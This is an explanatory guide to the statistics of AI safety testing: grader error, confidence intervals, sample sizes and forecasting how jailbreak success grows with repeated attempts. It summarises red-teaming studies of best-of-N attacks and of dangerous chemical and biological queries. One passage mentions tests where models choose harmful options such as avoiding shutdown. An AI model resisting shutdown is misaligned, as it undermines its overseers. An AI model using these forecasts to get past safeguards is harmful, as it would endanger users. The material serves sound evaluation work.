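A majority vote may need many verdicts. Yagubyan found that 11 were enough, on average, to match the majority of 50 verdicts 95% of the time, but on the hardest questions even 50 weren't enough. The majority can also be wrong. If a grader flags a safe response 60% of the time, a majority of three will flag it 65% of the time. A panel of different graders helps only if they make different mistakes, and Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their four graders almost always agreed and were usually wrong.

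**Human review** of flagged responses suits any-of-k tests well. With 100 safe prompts, 100 responses to each and a 1% false-alarm rate, reviewers would read about 100 responses instead of 10,000. They can also stop reading flagged responses to a prompt once they confirm one failure. To find failures that the grader missed, they also need to read a sample of the responses it didn't flag.

People can also disagree about what is unsafe. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), nine people labelled the same 40 responses. Their reliability score was 0.88 for the final verdict, but the scores for the two judgments behind it were only 0.54 (whether a response legitimised harmful behaviour) and 0.63 (whether it enabled that behaviour). One person then labelled each of the other 819 responses.

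**Correction** uses the grader's error rates to estimate the true failure rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. If s is the share of failures that the grader catches and q is the share of all responses that it flags, then

q = p × s + (1 − p) × f, so p = (q − f) / (s − f)

If a grader catches 90% of failures (s), wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses (f), and flags 3% of all responses (q), the corrected failure rate is 2.2%. Without correction, this grader would overstate any failure rate below about 9% and understate any above it. The formula applies to the rate per response. A tester can't use the error rates for single responses to correct an any-of-k rate, because an any-of-k rate has its own false-alarm rate, which is usually much higher.

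The tester needs human labels for some responses to estimate s and f. Lee and colleagues include the uncertainty in those estimates in their confidence interval. That uncertainty can be large when failures are rare. Two false alarms in 200 safe responses are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%. If the grader flags 3% of responses, the true failure rate could be about 3%, or it could be zero.

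The correction also becomes unstable when s is close to f, which means the grader barely distinguishes failures from safe responses. Fiedler (2026) warns in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* against using one set of error rates for several models. When graders marked two models' answers to biology questions, the graders' error rates differed greatly between the models. Using the same rates for both made the less accurate model look more accurate, with high apparent confidence.

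Error rates measured on a labelled sample may not apply to the rest of the same project. Maple and colleagues report that their automated grading flagged 37.9% of safe responses and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones. At those rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses. But the benchmark's overall unsafe rate was only 11.08% without jailbreaks and 18.65% with them, and correcting the first figure with the formula gives an impossible failure rate of −59%. The responses used to measure the errors were probably harder to grade than most of the benchmark. A tester who plans to correct a result should therefore have people label a random sample of responses from the same test.

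## How many samples a safety claim needs

A tester sees only some of the responses a model could give, so the measured failure rate will usually differ from the true one, even with a perfect grader. The likely size of the error depends on the number of responses, the number of prompts they answer and what the tester wants to claim. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations below assume a perfect grader and independent attempts.

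### One prompt with few failures

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated tests. The textbook method relies on the central limit theorem, a mathematical result by which the average of many independent outcomes roughly follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve. If f of n responses are failures, the interval for the failure rate p is

f/n ± 1.96 × √((f/n) × (1 − f/n) / n)

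This works badly when failures are rare. The table compares it with three alternatives for 20 responses to one prompt.

| Method | No failures in 20 | One failure in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0 to 0 | −4.6% to 14.6% |
| Wilson | 0 to 16.1% | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0 to 16.8% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 0.1% to 16.1% | 1.2% to 23.8% |

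The normal interval includes impossible negative failure rates when a test produces one failure, and it has zero width when a test produces none. With 20 responses to a prompt with p = 0.05, no failures occur in 36% of tests, and the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only 64% of the time. With 100 responses to a prompt with p = 0.01, the coverage is almost the same, 63%, because the test still produces only one failure on average.

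*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the normal method in simulated evaluations. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals captured the true rate 92.5% of the time. The simulations drew true rates evenly from 0 to 1, so the intervals will usually do worse in a safety test with rates near zero. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also did poorly. It can't help after zero failures, because every resample will also have zero failures.

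Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider Clopper-Pearson intervals too wide. The extra width may be worthwhile for safety claims. With 20 responses and a true rate of p = 0.05, the Wilson interval contains that rate in 92% of tests and the Clopper-Pearson interval in 98%. Reporting an interval matters much more than which one is used. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

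### When no response fails

If a prompt's failure rate is p, the chance of n clean responses in a row is (1 − p)^n. A high p makes such a run unlikely, so a tester who sees one can rule out every rate that would have produced it less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining rate satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

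| Clean responses | 95% upper bound on p | Failures in a million requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 259,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 29,500 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

After 300 responses without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million similar requests. It may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. To show that the rate is below one in 100 million, an operator would need about 300 million responses without a failure, so some researchers try to forecast rare failures from smaller samples instead.

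This bound puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. A two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval puts 2.5% on each side and gives an upper bound of about 3.7/n, so testers should state which they used. A grader that misses one failure in five also raises the bound on the true rate by a quarter, from 1% to 1.25% for 300 responses.

A tester can still support a claim after seeing a failure, but needs more responses. To claim a failure rate below 1%, the tester needs 299 responses if none fails, 473 if one does and 628 if two do. The tester has to choose the number of responses beforehand. If a model fails 1% of the time, a batch of 300 responses has a 5% chance of containing no failures, so someone who runs ten batches and reports only the best one has a 40% chance of reporting a batch with no failures.

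Stopping when the estimate seems to settle is also risky. Broadwater found that failure rates stabilised after roughly 20 to 50 responses per prompt and suggests stopping once they do. But a prompt with a 1% failure rate has a 61% chance of producing no failures in 50 responses, and its estimated rate would then look stable at zero. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a better rule, which is to add samples until the interval is as narrow as the tester decided in advance. It uses Bayesian intervals, which keep some width even after zero failures.

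### Many prompts with several responses each

Most safety claims cover more than one prompt. Suppose a tester picks P prompts at random from a large population of similar ones and draws m responses to each. The tester can derive the variance of the average failure rate in three steps.

1. For a prompt with failure rate p, the share of failures in m responses has variance p(1 − p)/m.
2. Prompts also differ in p. By the law of total variance, the measured rate of a randomly chosen prompt has a variance equal to the variance of p between prompts plus the average of p(1 − p)/m.
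3. Averaging over P independently chosen prompts divides that sum by P:

variance of the mean = (variance of p between prompts) / P + (average p(1 − p)) / (P × m)

More prompts reduce both parts of this variance, while more responses per prompt reduce only the part that comes from chance within prompts.

A model that fails half the time on 10% of prompts and never on the rest has an average failure rate of 5%. The variance of p between prompts is 0.1 × 0.25 − 0.05², or 0.0225, and the average p(1 − p) is 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025. The table below gives the standard errors for 100 prompts, in percentage points. Its last column assumes that the model can fail on exactly ten of the 100 prompts.

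| Responses per prompt | Claim about all similar prompts | Claim about these 100 prompts only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

For a claim about all similar prompts, the standard error can't fall below 1.5 points, however many responses the tester collects from the same prompts. Adding prompts can lower it further. A thousand responses give a standard error of 0.7 points if each answers a different prompt, 1.6 if they answer 100 prompts and 4.8 if they answer ten.

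If new prompts cost nothing, one response per prompt is always the most precise way to estimate the average over a population. But someone has to write and check each prompt. If that costs as much as c extra responses, the best number of responses per prompt is

m = √(c × average p(1 − p) / variance of p between prompts)

In the example, m is about 3 if a prompt costs as much as 10 responses, and about 11 if it costs as much as 100.

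Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied the two-part formula to language model testing and advised repeating questions only until the within-question part is small compared with the between-question part. If the questions' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, getting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, four answers cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. Messing reached a similar conclusion with MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Differences between questions were the largest source of variance, so the best plan was to add questions until none were left and then try new wordings.

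Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove noise. In the same example of evenly spread success rates, if each answer is a single true-or-false token, greedy decoding turns every question's success rate into 0 or 1. This removes the variance within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4. Since 1/4 is also the total variance of one sampled answer per question, the tester gains no precision and measures the model at a different temperature setting.

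### What the claim covers

A common formula for confidence intervals uses the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. This formula is valid for a claim about similar questions in general, but NIST found that it gives intervals that are too wide for a claim about only the questions in the test.

A tester may also use part of a benchmark to make a claim about all of it. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows that the between-prompt part then shrinks by the fraction of the benchmark tested. Testing 100 of 400 prompts removes a quarter of that part, and testing all 400 removes it.

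A claim about the worst prompt needs many responses to every prompt. If a tester collects 1,000 responses and all are clean, the conclusion they can draw at 95% confidence depends on how many prompts the responses were spread across.

| Design | Average rate on the tested prompts | Average rate on all similar prompts | Rate on the worst tested prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 1 response each | 0.3% | 0.3% | 95% |
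| 100 prompts, 10 each | 0.3% | 3.0% | 25.9% |
| 10 prompts, 100 each | 0.3% | 25.9% | 3.0% |
| 1 prompt, 1,000 responses | 0.3% | 95% | 0.3% |

The bound for the worst tested prompt is 1 − 0.05^(1/m), because one prompt could account for all the risk and the tester has only m responses to it. Lowering that bound to 1% for 100 prompts would take about 300 responses to each, or 30,000 in total. Broadwater used roughly 1,800 tokens to generate and grade one response, so at that rate 30,000 responses would take 54 million tokens.

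For all similar prompts, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/P), or about 3/P. Each prompt counts as one trial, which is clean only if all m responses are clean. If all P trials are clean, the bound applies to the rate at which at least one of m responses fails, and the single-response failure rate can't be higher than that rate. Repeats can't lower the bound without some assumption about how failure rates vary across prompts. For example, if every prompt either always fails or never does, a second response to the same prompt adds no information.

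When some responses fail, the prompt with the most failures usually has a lower true failure rate than the test shows. If 100 prompts all have a failure rate of 5% and each gets 20 responses, the worst will most likely show four failures, or 20%. The worst prompt's failure rate therefore needs to be measured again on a new batch of responses, as does that of the worst of several decoding settings.

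Even when a claim covers only the tested prompts, repeating each prompt a few times helps show how precise the average is. In the earlier example of two sets of 100 requests, sampling one response per request gives the exact average for the set in which five requests always fail, but the average has a standard error of 2.2 points for the set in which every request fails 5% of the time.

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, tell such cases apart by repeating only some of the tasks. They had five recorded runs for each of 880 coding tasks, and used only 1,100 of the 4,400 results. They took one run of every task and a second run of 220 randomly chosen tasks, then counted how often the two runs disagreed. If the runs rarely disagree, the interval can be narrower. For 15 of 16 model configurations, this method gave narrower intervals on average than picking 1,100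 results at random, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The intervals are for the average of the 4,400 recorded runs, so a claim about future runs would need a somewhat wider interval.

### Repeats of a prompt are not new prompts

Suppose a tester draws 100 responses to each of ten prompts and finds no failures. The model from the earlier example, which has an average failure rate of 5%, would pass this test 35% of the time, because that is the chance that all ten prompts come from the 90% on which it never fails. It would have almost no chance of passing a test with 1,000 different prompts. The tester would therefore be wrong to treat the 1,000 responses as independent and conclude that the failure rate across all similar prompts is below 0.3%.

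Responses to the same prompt share its failure rate, so once the tester knows that rate well, further responses reveal little about other prompts. Clustered standard errors allow for this by treating each prompt as the unit of analysis. With the same number of responses per prompt, the calculation is simple. The tester works out the failure rate f_i for each prompt, averages these to get f̄, and computes

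standard error = √(Σ (f_i − f̄)² / (P × (P − 1)))

The variation among the f_i already includes both parts of the two-level variance. In the example with 100 prompts and ten responses each, using it gives about 1.6 points on average, while pooling the 1,000 responses would give 0.7.

The same method works for groups of related prompts, such as translations or rewordings of one request. Miller applied it to Anthropic models' results on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Clustering by passage gave a standard error of 1.34 points, three times the 0.44 from treating every question as independent. A safety benchmark that rewords each of 50 harmful requests 20 ways should likewise treat its 1,000 prompts as 50 groups when calculating the standard error.

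Clustered standard errors need a reasonable number of groups, and they are zero when the test finds no failures. In simulations with little data, Bowyer and colleagues found that confidence intervals based on them contained the true value too rarely.

### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model describes how failure rates vary between prompts. It assumes that each prompt's failure rate comes from a common distribution, and that the responses to that prompt then fail at that rate. The average and spread of the distribution are estimated from the data, so each prompt's estimated rate also depends on the results for the other prompts. If the distribution is a beta distribution with an average of 5% and a very wide spread (its two parameters adding up to 1), a prompt with no failures in ten responses gets an estimated rate of about 0.5% instead of zero.

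Bowyer and colleagues fitted such a model to their grouped questions. It was the only method they tried whose intervals contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size. But the comparison favoured it, because they had generated the data from the same model with the same prior assumptions. A beta distribution may also poorly describe a safety test in which most prompts never fail and a few fail often.

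NIST uses a related method, the generalised linear mixed model, and tested it with 22 language models on three benchmarks. The method often gave narrower intervals for performance on similar questions, but it requires more assumptions. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied it to benchmarks that include safety questions. Each prompt had its own baseline, so that repeated runs didn't count as new prompts.

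In November 2026 Milletarì and Kundu set out a three-level hierarchy for testing agents. A scenario is a set of tools and a starting situation, such as a shop's database. Each scenario contains tasks, and the agent attempts each task several times. Milletarì and Kundu assume that tasks are independent draws from a population and that attempts are independent once the task is fixed, which leads to the same two-part variance formula.

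In their example with 20 simulated tasks and 20 attempts each, pooling gave a standard error of 2.5 points instead of 7.3. They drew the tasks' success rates evenly from 0 to 1, and the measured average was 48%. Variation between tasks contributed about 7.0 points to the standard error and chance within tasks contributed 2.0 (the parts add as squares). With 100 attempts per task, the pooled figure would drop to about 1.1 points, but the actual standard error for 20 tasks drawn this way can't fall below about 6.5, however many attempts each task gets.

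The same calculation can be repeated at higher levels, with scenarios as the units. In Milletarì and Kundu's data, Qwen3.8-27B had average success rates between 46% and 64% in five areas of business. Its overall average of 52% has a standard error of about 1.5 points if the claim covers only similar tasks in those five areas, but about 3.3 points if the areas are treated as a sample of business in general. Categories of harm raise the same problem, since a test of five categories provides only five observations of how failure rates vary between categories.

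None of these methods can correct a poor selection of prompts. Milletarì and Kundu point out that random selection of a benchmark's tasks is an assumption, and that the benchmark's designers may have chosen them deliberately. Many safety benchmarks consist of requests that someone wrote or picked because they seemed dangerous. An interval for "similar prompts" then describes other prompts that the same process might have produced, and those prompts may not resemble what users send.

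### Comparing two models

A claim that one model is safer than another usually needs more data than a rough estimate for either. Testing both models on the same prompts helps, because prompts that are hard for both then add less noise to the difference. Miller gives a formula for the number of prompts. With m responses per prompt from each model, a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d, it is

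P = 7.85 × (variance between prompts of the difference in p + sum of the two models' average p(1 − p) / m) / d²

Suppose one model fails half the time on 10% of prompts, and a safer model fails half the time on only half of those prompts. Their average failure rates are 5% and 2.5%. To detect the difference, a tester needs about 620 prompts with one response per prompt from each model, or about 200 prompts with ten. Repeats reduce the number of prompts by two thirds but triple the number of responses.

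### What a report should state

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for comments on draft guidance until March 2026, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge. For a failure rate, readers need at least the following:

- **Settings:** the model version, any standing instructions, the temperature, top-p and top-k, the reasoning mode and any safeguards around the model.
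- **Sample size (n):** the number of prompts, how the tester chose them, and the number of responses to each, as well as the total.
- **Attempts (k):** whether the result is a single-attempt, any-of-k or all-of-k rate, and whether the attempts used the same prompt.
- **Unit of analysis:** whether the tester averaged over responses, prompts or groups of prompts, and whether the claim extends beyond those in the test.
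- **Interval:** the method, the confidence level, and whether the bound is one-sided or two-sided.
- **Grader:** what counts as a failure, who or what applied that definition and at what settings, and how often the grader was wrong on a random sample that people labelled.

High agreement between the grader and people does not justify running statistics on the grader's raw labels. Arawjo describes a case in which a grader in "substantial agreement" with people would have led a researcher to publish a false finding. Arawjo's software uses a set of human labels to correct both the estimate and its interval, and does not make the correction with fewer than 15 human labels.

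A report can give all this in a few sentences, as in this invented example: "At temperature 1, with top-p and top-k off and reasoning on, the March version of the model gave no harmful answers in 1,000 responses, ten to each of 100 requests drawn at random from a benchmark of 20,000. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the average single-attempt failure rate is 0.3% for those 100 requests. For the whole benchmark it is 3.0%, because each request then counts as one unit. The any-of-10 rate for the whole benchmark is also below 3.0%. The grader was a language model run at temperature 0. It missed three of 50 harmful answers when two people checked it, and these bounds do not allow for its errors."

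## Predicting failures beyond the number of samples tested

A tester who collects 100 responses to each prompt can measure how many prompts produce at least one failure in that sample. A popular model may receive similar requests millions of times, and few testers can run a test that large. Researchers therefore fit a formula to the results of a small test and use it to predict the results of a larger one. The prediction depends on how failure rates differ between prompts, which the average failure rate doesn't show.

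### Why the average is not enough

Benchmarks with the same average failure rate can have very different any-of-k rates, as in the earlier example of two sets of 100 requests. For a whole benchmark,

any-of-k rate = 1 − average of (1 − p)^k

The table compares four benchmarks that all have an average failure rate of 1%. In the second row, failure rates vary smoothly and many are close to zero. (They follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.3 and 29.7.)

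| Failure rates in the benchmark | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| Smooth variation, many near zero | 1% | 8.4% | 35.9% | 65.6% |
| 10% of prompts at 10%, the rest at zero | 1% | 6.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1% of prompts at 100%, the rest at zero | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

After k attempts, a prompt with a failure rate far above 1/k has almost certainly failed at least once, and one with a rate far below 1/k almost certainly hasn't. The any-of-k rate for large k therefore depends on how many prompts have failure rates below about 1/k. A small test reveals little about those prompts. In 100 attempts, a prompt that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of never failing, and one that fails once in 100,000 has a 99.9% chance, so the two will usually look the same.

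Scenarios differed in vulnerability in the hardest coding test in Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card. As many as four of the 40 scenarios had no successful attempts, even though at least 19% of attempts succeeded against every model. If all the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, 200 attempts at each would almost certainly have produced a success in every one. This calculation is approximate because the attacker adapts to earlier results, so its attempts aren't fully independent.

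### A power law for repeated attempts

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecasting method called SABER. In the paper's notation, N is the number of attempts and ASR@N is the any-of-N rate. SABER assumes that each harmful request has a fixed failure rate p, that attempts at the same request are independent, and that the values of p across requests follow a beta distribution. The density of this distribution is proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1), where α and β are its two parameters.

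The prediction follows in three steps.

1. A request with failure rate p gets through N attempts without a failure with probability (1 − p)^N. For large N, most of the requests that do so have a p below about 1/N.
2. Under a beta distribution, the share of requests with a p below a small number x is roughly proportional to x^α.
3. Setting x to 1/N makes the share of requests that haven't failed roughly proportional to N^(−α), which gives

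ASR@N ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

The constant C equals Γ(α + β) / Γ(β), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Feng and colleagues estimate α and β by finding the values that make the observed numbers of failures most likely. Their preferred version then replaces C with the any-of-n rate measured in the small test, where n is the number of attempts per request:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

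Suppose 40% of requests fail at least once in 100 attempts, and α is 0.3. Then 60% haven't failed after 100 attempts. For 1,000 attempts, (100/1,000)^0.3 is about 0.50, so the formula predicts that 30% still won't have failed and 70% will have. Each further tenfold increase in attempts halves the remaining share again, so the forecast for 10,000 attempts is 85%. The forecast's accuracy depends on how well the small test measures α. With an α of 0.2, the forecast for 1,000 attempts would be 62%, and with 0.4 it would be 76%.

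Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 requests from HarmBench, using every combination of three attack methods, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two graders. Each attempt used newly generated attack text, so p includes chance variation in the attack, the response and the grader's verdict. With 100 attempts per request, their forecasts for 1,000 attempts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. The baseline was off by 12.04 points. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but the 12 errors in its results table average 1.66.)

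The baseline is easy to beat because it is the biased shortcut of using each request's observed failure rate as p. It predicts that a request with no failures in 100 attempts will never fail, whereas SABER allows that such a request may have a small but positive failure rate.

The test was also fairly easy. It increased the number of attempts only tenfold, and in eight of the 12 combinations the true rate at 1,000 attempts was above 92%, so a forecast could overestimate it by less than 8 points. SABER's forecast was too low in nine of the 12, which is the more dangerous kind of error for a safety forecast. In the worst case, it predicted that 82.5% of requests would fail, when the true figure was 88.6%.

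SABER can also work with very little data. In one combination, ten attempts per request were enough to predict the any-of-50 rate to within 0.3 points, while the baseline missed by almost 23. Testing fewer requests made the forecasts slightly less accurate, with the average error rising from 1.7 points with all 159 requests to 2.9 with 40.

The number of attempts tested (N) can change which attack looks most dangerous. On GPT-4.1-mini, with one of the graders, one attack method had a lower success rate than another on a single attempt but overtook it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, its success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the other method. Testing with one attempt per request would therefore have misidentified the greater threat to a model that faces persistent attackers.

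The formula also predicts how many attempts it takes for a given share of requests to fail. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to predict that 95% of requests would fail within 466 attempts, and the true number was 484. In the worked example, the same calculation gives about 400,000 attempts, a far longer extrapolation than any they tested. From the same starting point, a smaller α makes the predicted risk grow more slowly, so the paper's explanation, which associates a small α with risk that grows quickly, is backwards.

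### Getting more from a small test

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, had already used a beta distribution in much the same way to predict jailbreaks and success on mathematics and programming problems. They explain why a common alternative, fitting a straight line to the results on a logarithmic plot, works badly.

One reason is that the line may describe only the prompts that fail easily. Suppose 90% of prompts fail 20% of the time, and the other 10% fail once in 1,000 attempts. After five attempts, 39% of prompts haven't failed, and after ten, 20% haven't. A straight line through the logarithms of these figures predicts that under 2% won't have failed after 100 attempts. The true figure is 9%, because almost all the remaining prompts are ones that rarely fail.

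The points on the plot also come from the same responses, so they aren't independent, and some are more precise than others. Ordinary regression doesn't account for either problem. In the experiments, it often predicted success rates above 100%.

Kazdan and colleagues also change how a tester divides a fixed number of attempts among prompts. They give each new attempt to the prompt with the fewest failures so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. Prompts that fail 25% and 75% of the time are both almost certain to fail within 1,000 attempts, so measuring their rates more precisely wouldn't improve the forecast. For a simpler estimator, the researchers calculate that the best number of attempts at a prompt is proportional to √(p × (1 − p)^(2k − 1)), where p is the prompt's failure rate and k is the number of attempts the forecast covers. This is highest at p = 1/(2k),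 so for k = 1,000 the tester should concentrate on prompts that fail about once in 2,000 attempts. The tester can't know in advance which prompts those are, but can approximate this by giving more attempts to the prompts with the fewest failures.

Kazdan and colleagues checked their forecasts against recordings of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems per benchmark. For k up to 1,000, their method was usually the most accurate. The contribution of the new allocation of attempts was unclear on the real benchmarks, but in simulations it helped a great deal when many prompts failed easily and only one rarely failed.

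Both methods assume a beta distribution, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that the assumption is right. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that if the true failure rates didn't follow that distribution, their forecast wouldn't be exact even with unlimited data. Their 10,000 attempts per problem are also too few to measure failure rates below about one in 10,000.

### Slow growth and fast growth

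A power law implies that some prompts are almost perfectly safe, however many attempts an attacker makes. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, prove what happens under more general conditions. For large k, the share of prompts that haven't failed is approximately

C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

The constant ν plays the same role as α in SABER, and μ depends on the safest prompts. If some prompts have failure rates arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and only the power law is left. If every prompt has a failure rate above some minimum, μ is approximately that minimum, and the share of prompts that haven't failed eventually shrinks exponentially.

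In the SABER example, the forecast for 1,000 attempts was 70%. If no prompt had a failure rate below 0.1%, the extra factor would raise it to about 88%. At 10,000 attempts, practically every prompt would have failed, compared with 85% under the power law. But at 100 attempts the extra factor is 0.90, an effect small enough that a tester could easily mistake it for noise or a slightly different α. Data from 100 attempts per prompt may therefore fit both formulas well, even though their predictions for larger numbers of attempts are very different.

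Halder and colleagues found that, without an attack, failures grew as a power law. Under a strong attack, growth stayed close to a power law for an OpenAI model they call GPT-Turbo-4.5 but was much faster for Llama 3.2 3B. They suggest that when an attack is strong relative to a model's safety training, even the safest prompts have some chance of failure.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) offers another explanation for exponential growth. A benchmark has a limited number of prompts. Once all but the most resistant prompt have failed, the rest of the curve depends only on that prompt's failure rate and must be exponential. To test this, Biroli ran 10,000 attempts at each of 400 harmful prompts and recalculated the results for random subsets of them. The curves for smaller subsets became exponential earlier.

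The switch in those results therefore came from the benchmark's size rather than the model. Halder and colleagues used different attacks from Biroli, so the fast growth they observed may have a different cause. But even an exponential curve that accurately describes 400 prompts can't show that every similar prompt will fail at least as often as the safest one tested.

Biroli also found that no single power law fitted the results. With one grader, the exponent, which SABER treats as a constant α, rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred. A tenfold increase in attempts reduces the share of prompts that haven't failed by about a fifth if the exponent is 0.1, and by 99% if it is 2. A forecast based on the early part of such a curve would badly underestimate later failures.

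Biroli's alternative assumes that the logarithms of the prompts' failure rates roughly follow a bell curve, which implies fewer extremely safe prompts than a beta distribution does. It used data from up to 100 attempts to predict the share of prompts that wouldn't have failed after as many as 10,000, and its estimates were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. With SABER's beta distribution, they were off by a factor of about 1.7 for one Qwen model and about 2 for another. For the smaller model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, which may be why a test that stopped at 1,000 didn't reveal a larger problem.

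However, this forecast used 30,000 responses per prompt, more than the 10,000 in the test it was predicting. Each "attempt" in the small test was a different variation of the prompt, and Biroli used 300 responses to each of the 100 variations. The comparison supports Biroli's choice of distribution, but it doesn't show that a tester with only 100 responses per prompt could forecast equally well.

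### From tested queries to new ones

The methods above predict what happens when people try the same requests many times, and their forecasts depend most on the prompts that are least likely to fail. Jones and colleagues instead predict what happens when a model receives many new queries from the same source. Their forecast depends most on the few prompts that are most likely to fail, and a small test may not include any of them.

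They convert each query's failure rate into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural ones, and a higher p gives a higher score. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that the tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it:

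log(1/n) = a × score(n) + b

Here score(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, and a and b are the constants that describe the line.

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries finds that one query in 100 has a failure rate of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a failure rate of at least 1%. If these two points lie on the line, the forecast is as follows.

| Share of queries | Score | Failure rate at or above | Source |
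|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −0.83 | 10% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.14 | 32% | forecast |

The score rises by 0.69 in each row, which in this example is the same as taking the square root of the failure rate. The most dangerous query in the test fails about 1% of the time, but 100,000 similar queries would probably include one that fails about a third of the time.

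Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest failure rate among n queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose failure rate exceeds a chosen threshold. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once, and it can be high even if no single query is likely to fail.

### How accurate the query forecasts were

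In the main experiment, a language model wrote queries that asked for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100, 500 or 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and the base versions of both. Sampling would have required an enormous number of responses to estimate very low failure rates, so they chose one harmful text for each substance and calculated its probability from the token probabilities. This method is precise and takes little compute, but it leaves out every other wording of the same harmful answer.

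The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The forecasts usually showed roughly how serious a risk was, but a tester couldn't rely on any one of them.

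Jones and colleagues compared the Gumbel method with one that fits a bell curve to all the scores, not just the ten highest. The bell-curve method had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. An unbiased method would underestimate the risk about half the time, so the Gumbel method tends to overestimate it. Even so, about one in three of its forecasts would make a model look safer than it is.

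The Gumbel forecasts had a larger advantage for behaviour frequency, where they were off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude and the bell-curve forecasts by between 3.3 and 4.0. For aggregate risk, with 1,000 test queries, the Gumbel forecasts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude and the bell-curve forecasts by 2.5.

In a smaller experiment that was closer to an ordinary safety test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries. They counted a response as a failure if it contained a keyword associated with the dangerous instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would have a failure rate above 50%. This took at least a million responses, but a tester could avoid many of them by stopping early on queries that are unlikely to be among the ten most dangerous.

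The method also worked on a different kind of failure. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions for a model and measured how often each led it to choose a harmful option in a multiple-choice question, such as avoiding shutdown. The method's forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve's. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not predict what it would do in a real task.

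None of these tests extended a forecast by more than about three orders of magnitude. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would cover six. Jones and colleagues argue that this takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but the effect of a small error in the slope grows with every factor of ten. In another of their experiments, the forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further they extended.

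### What can make a forecast fail

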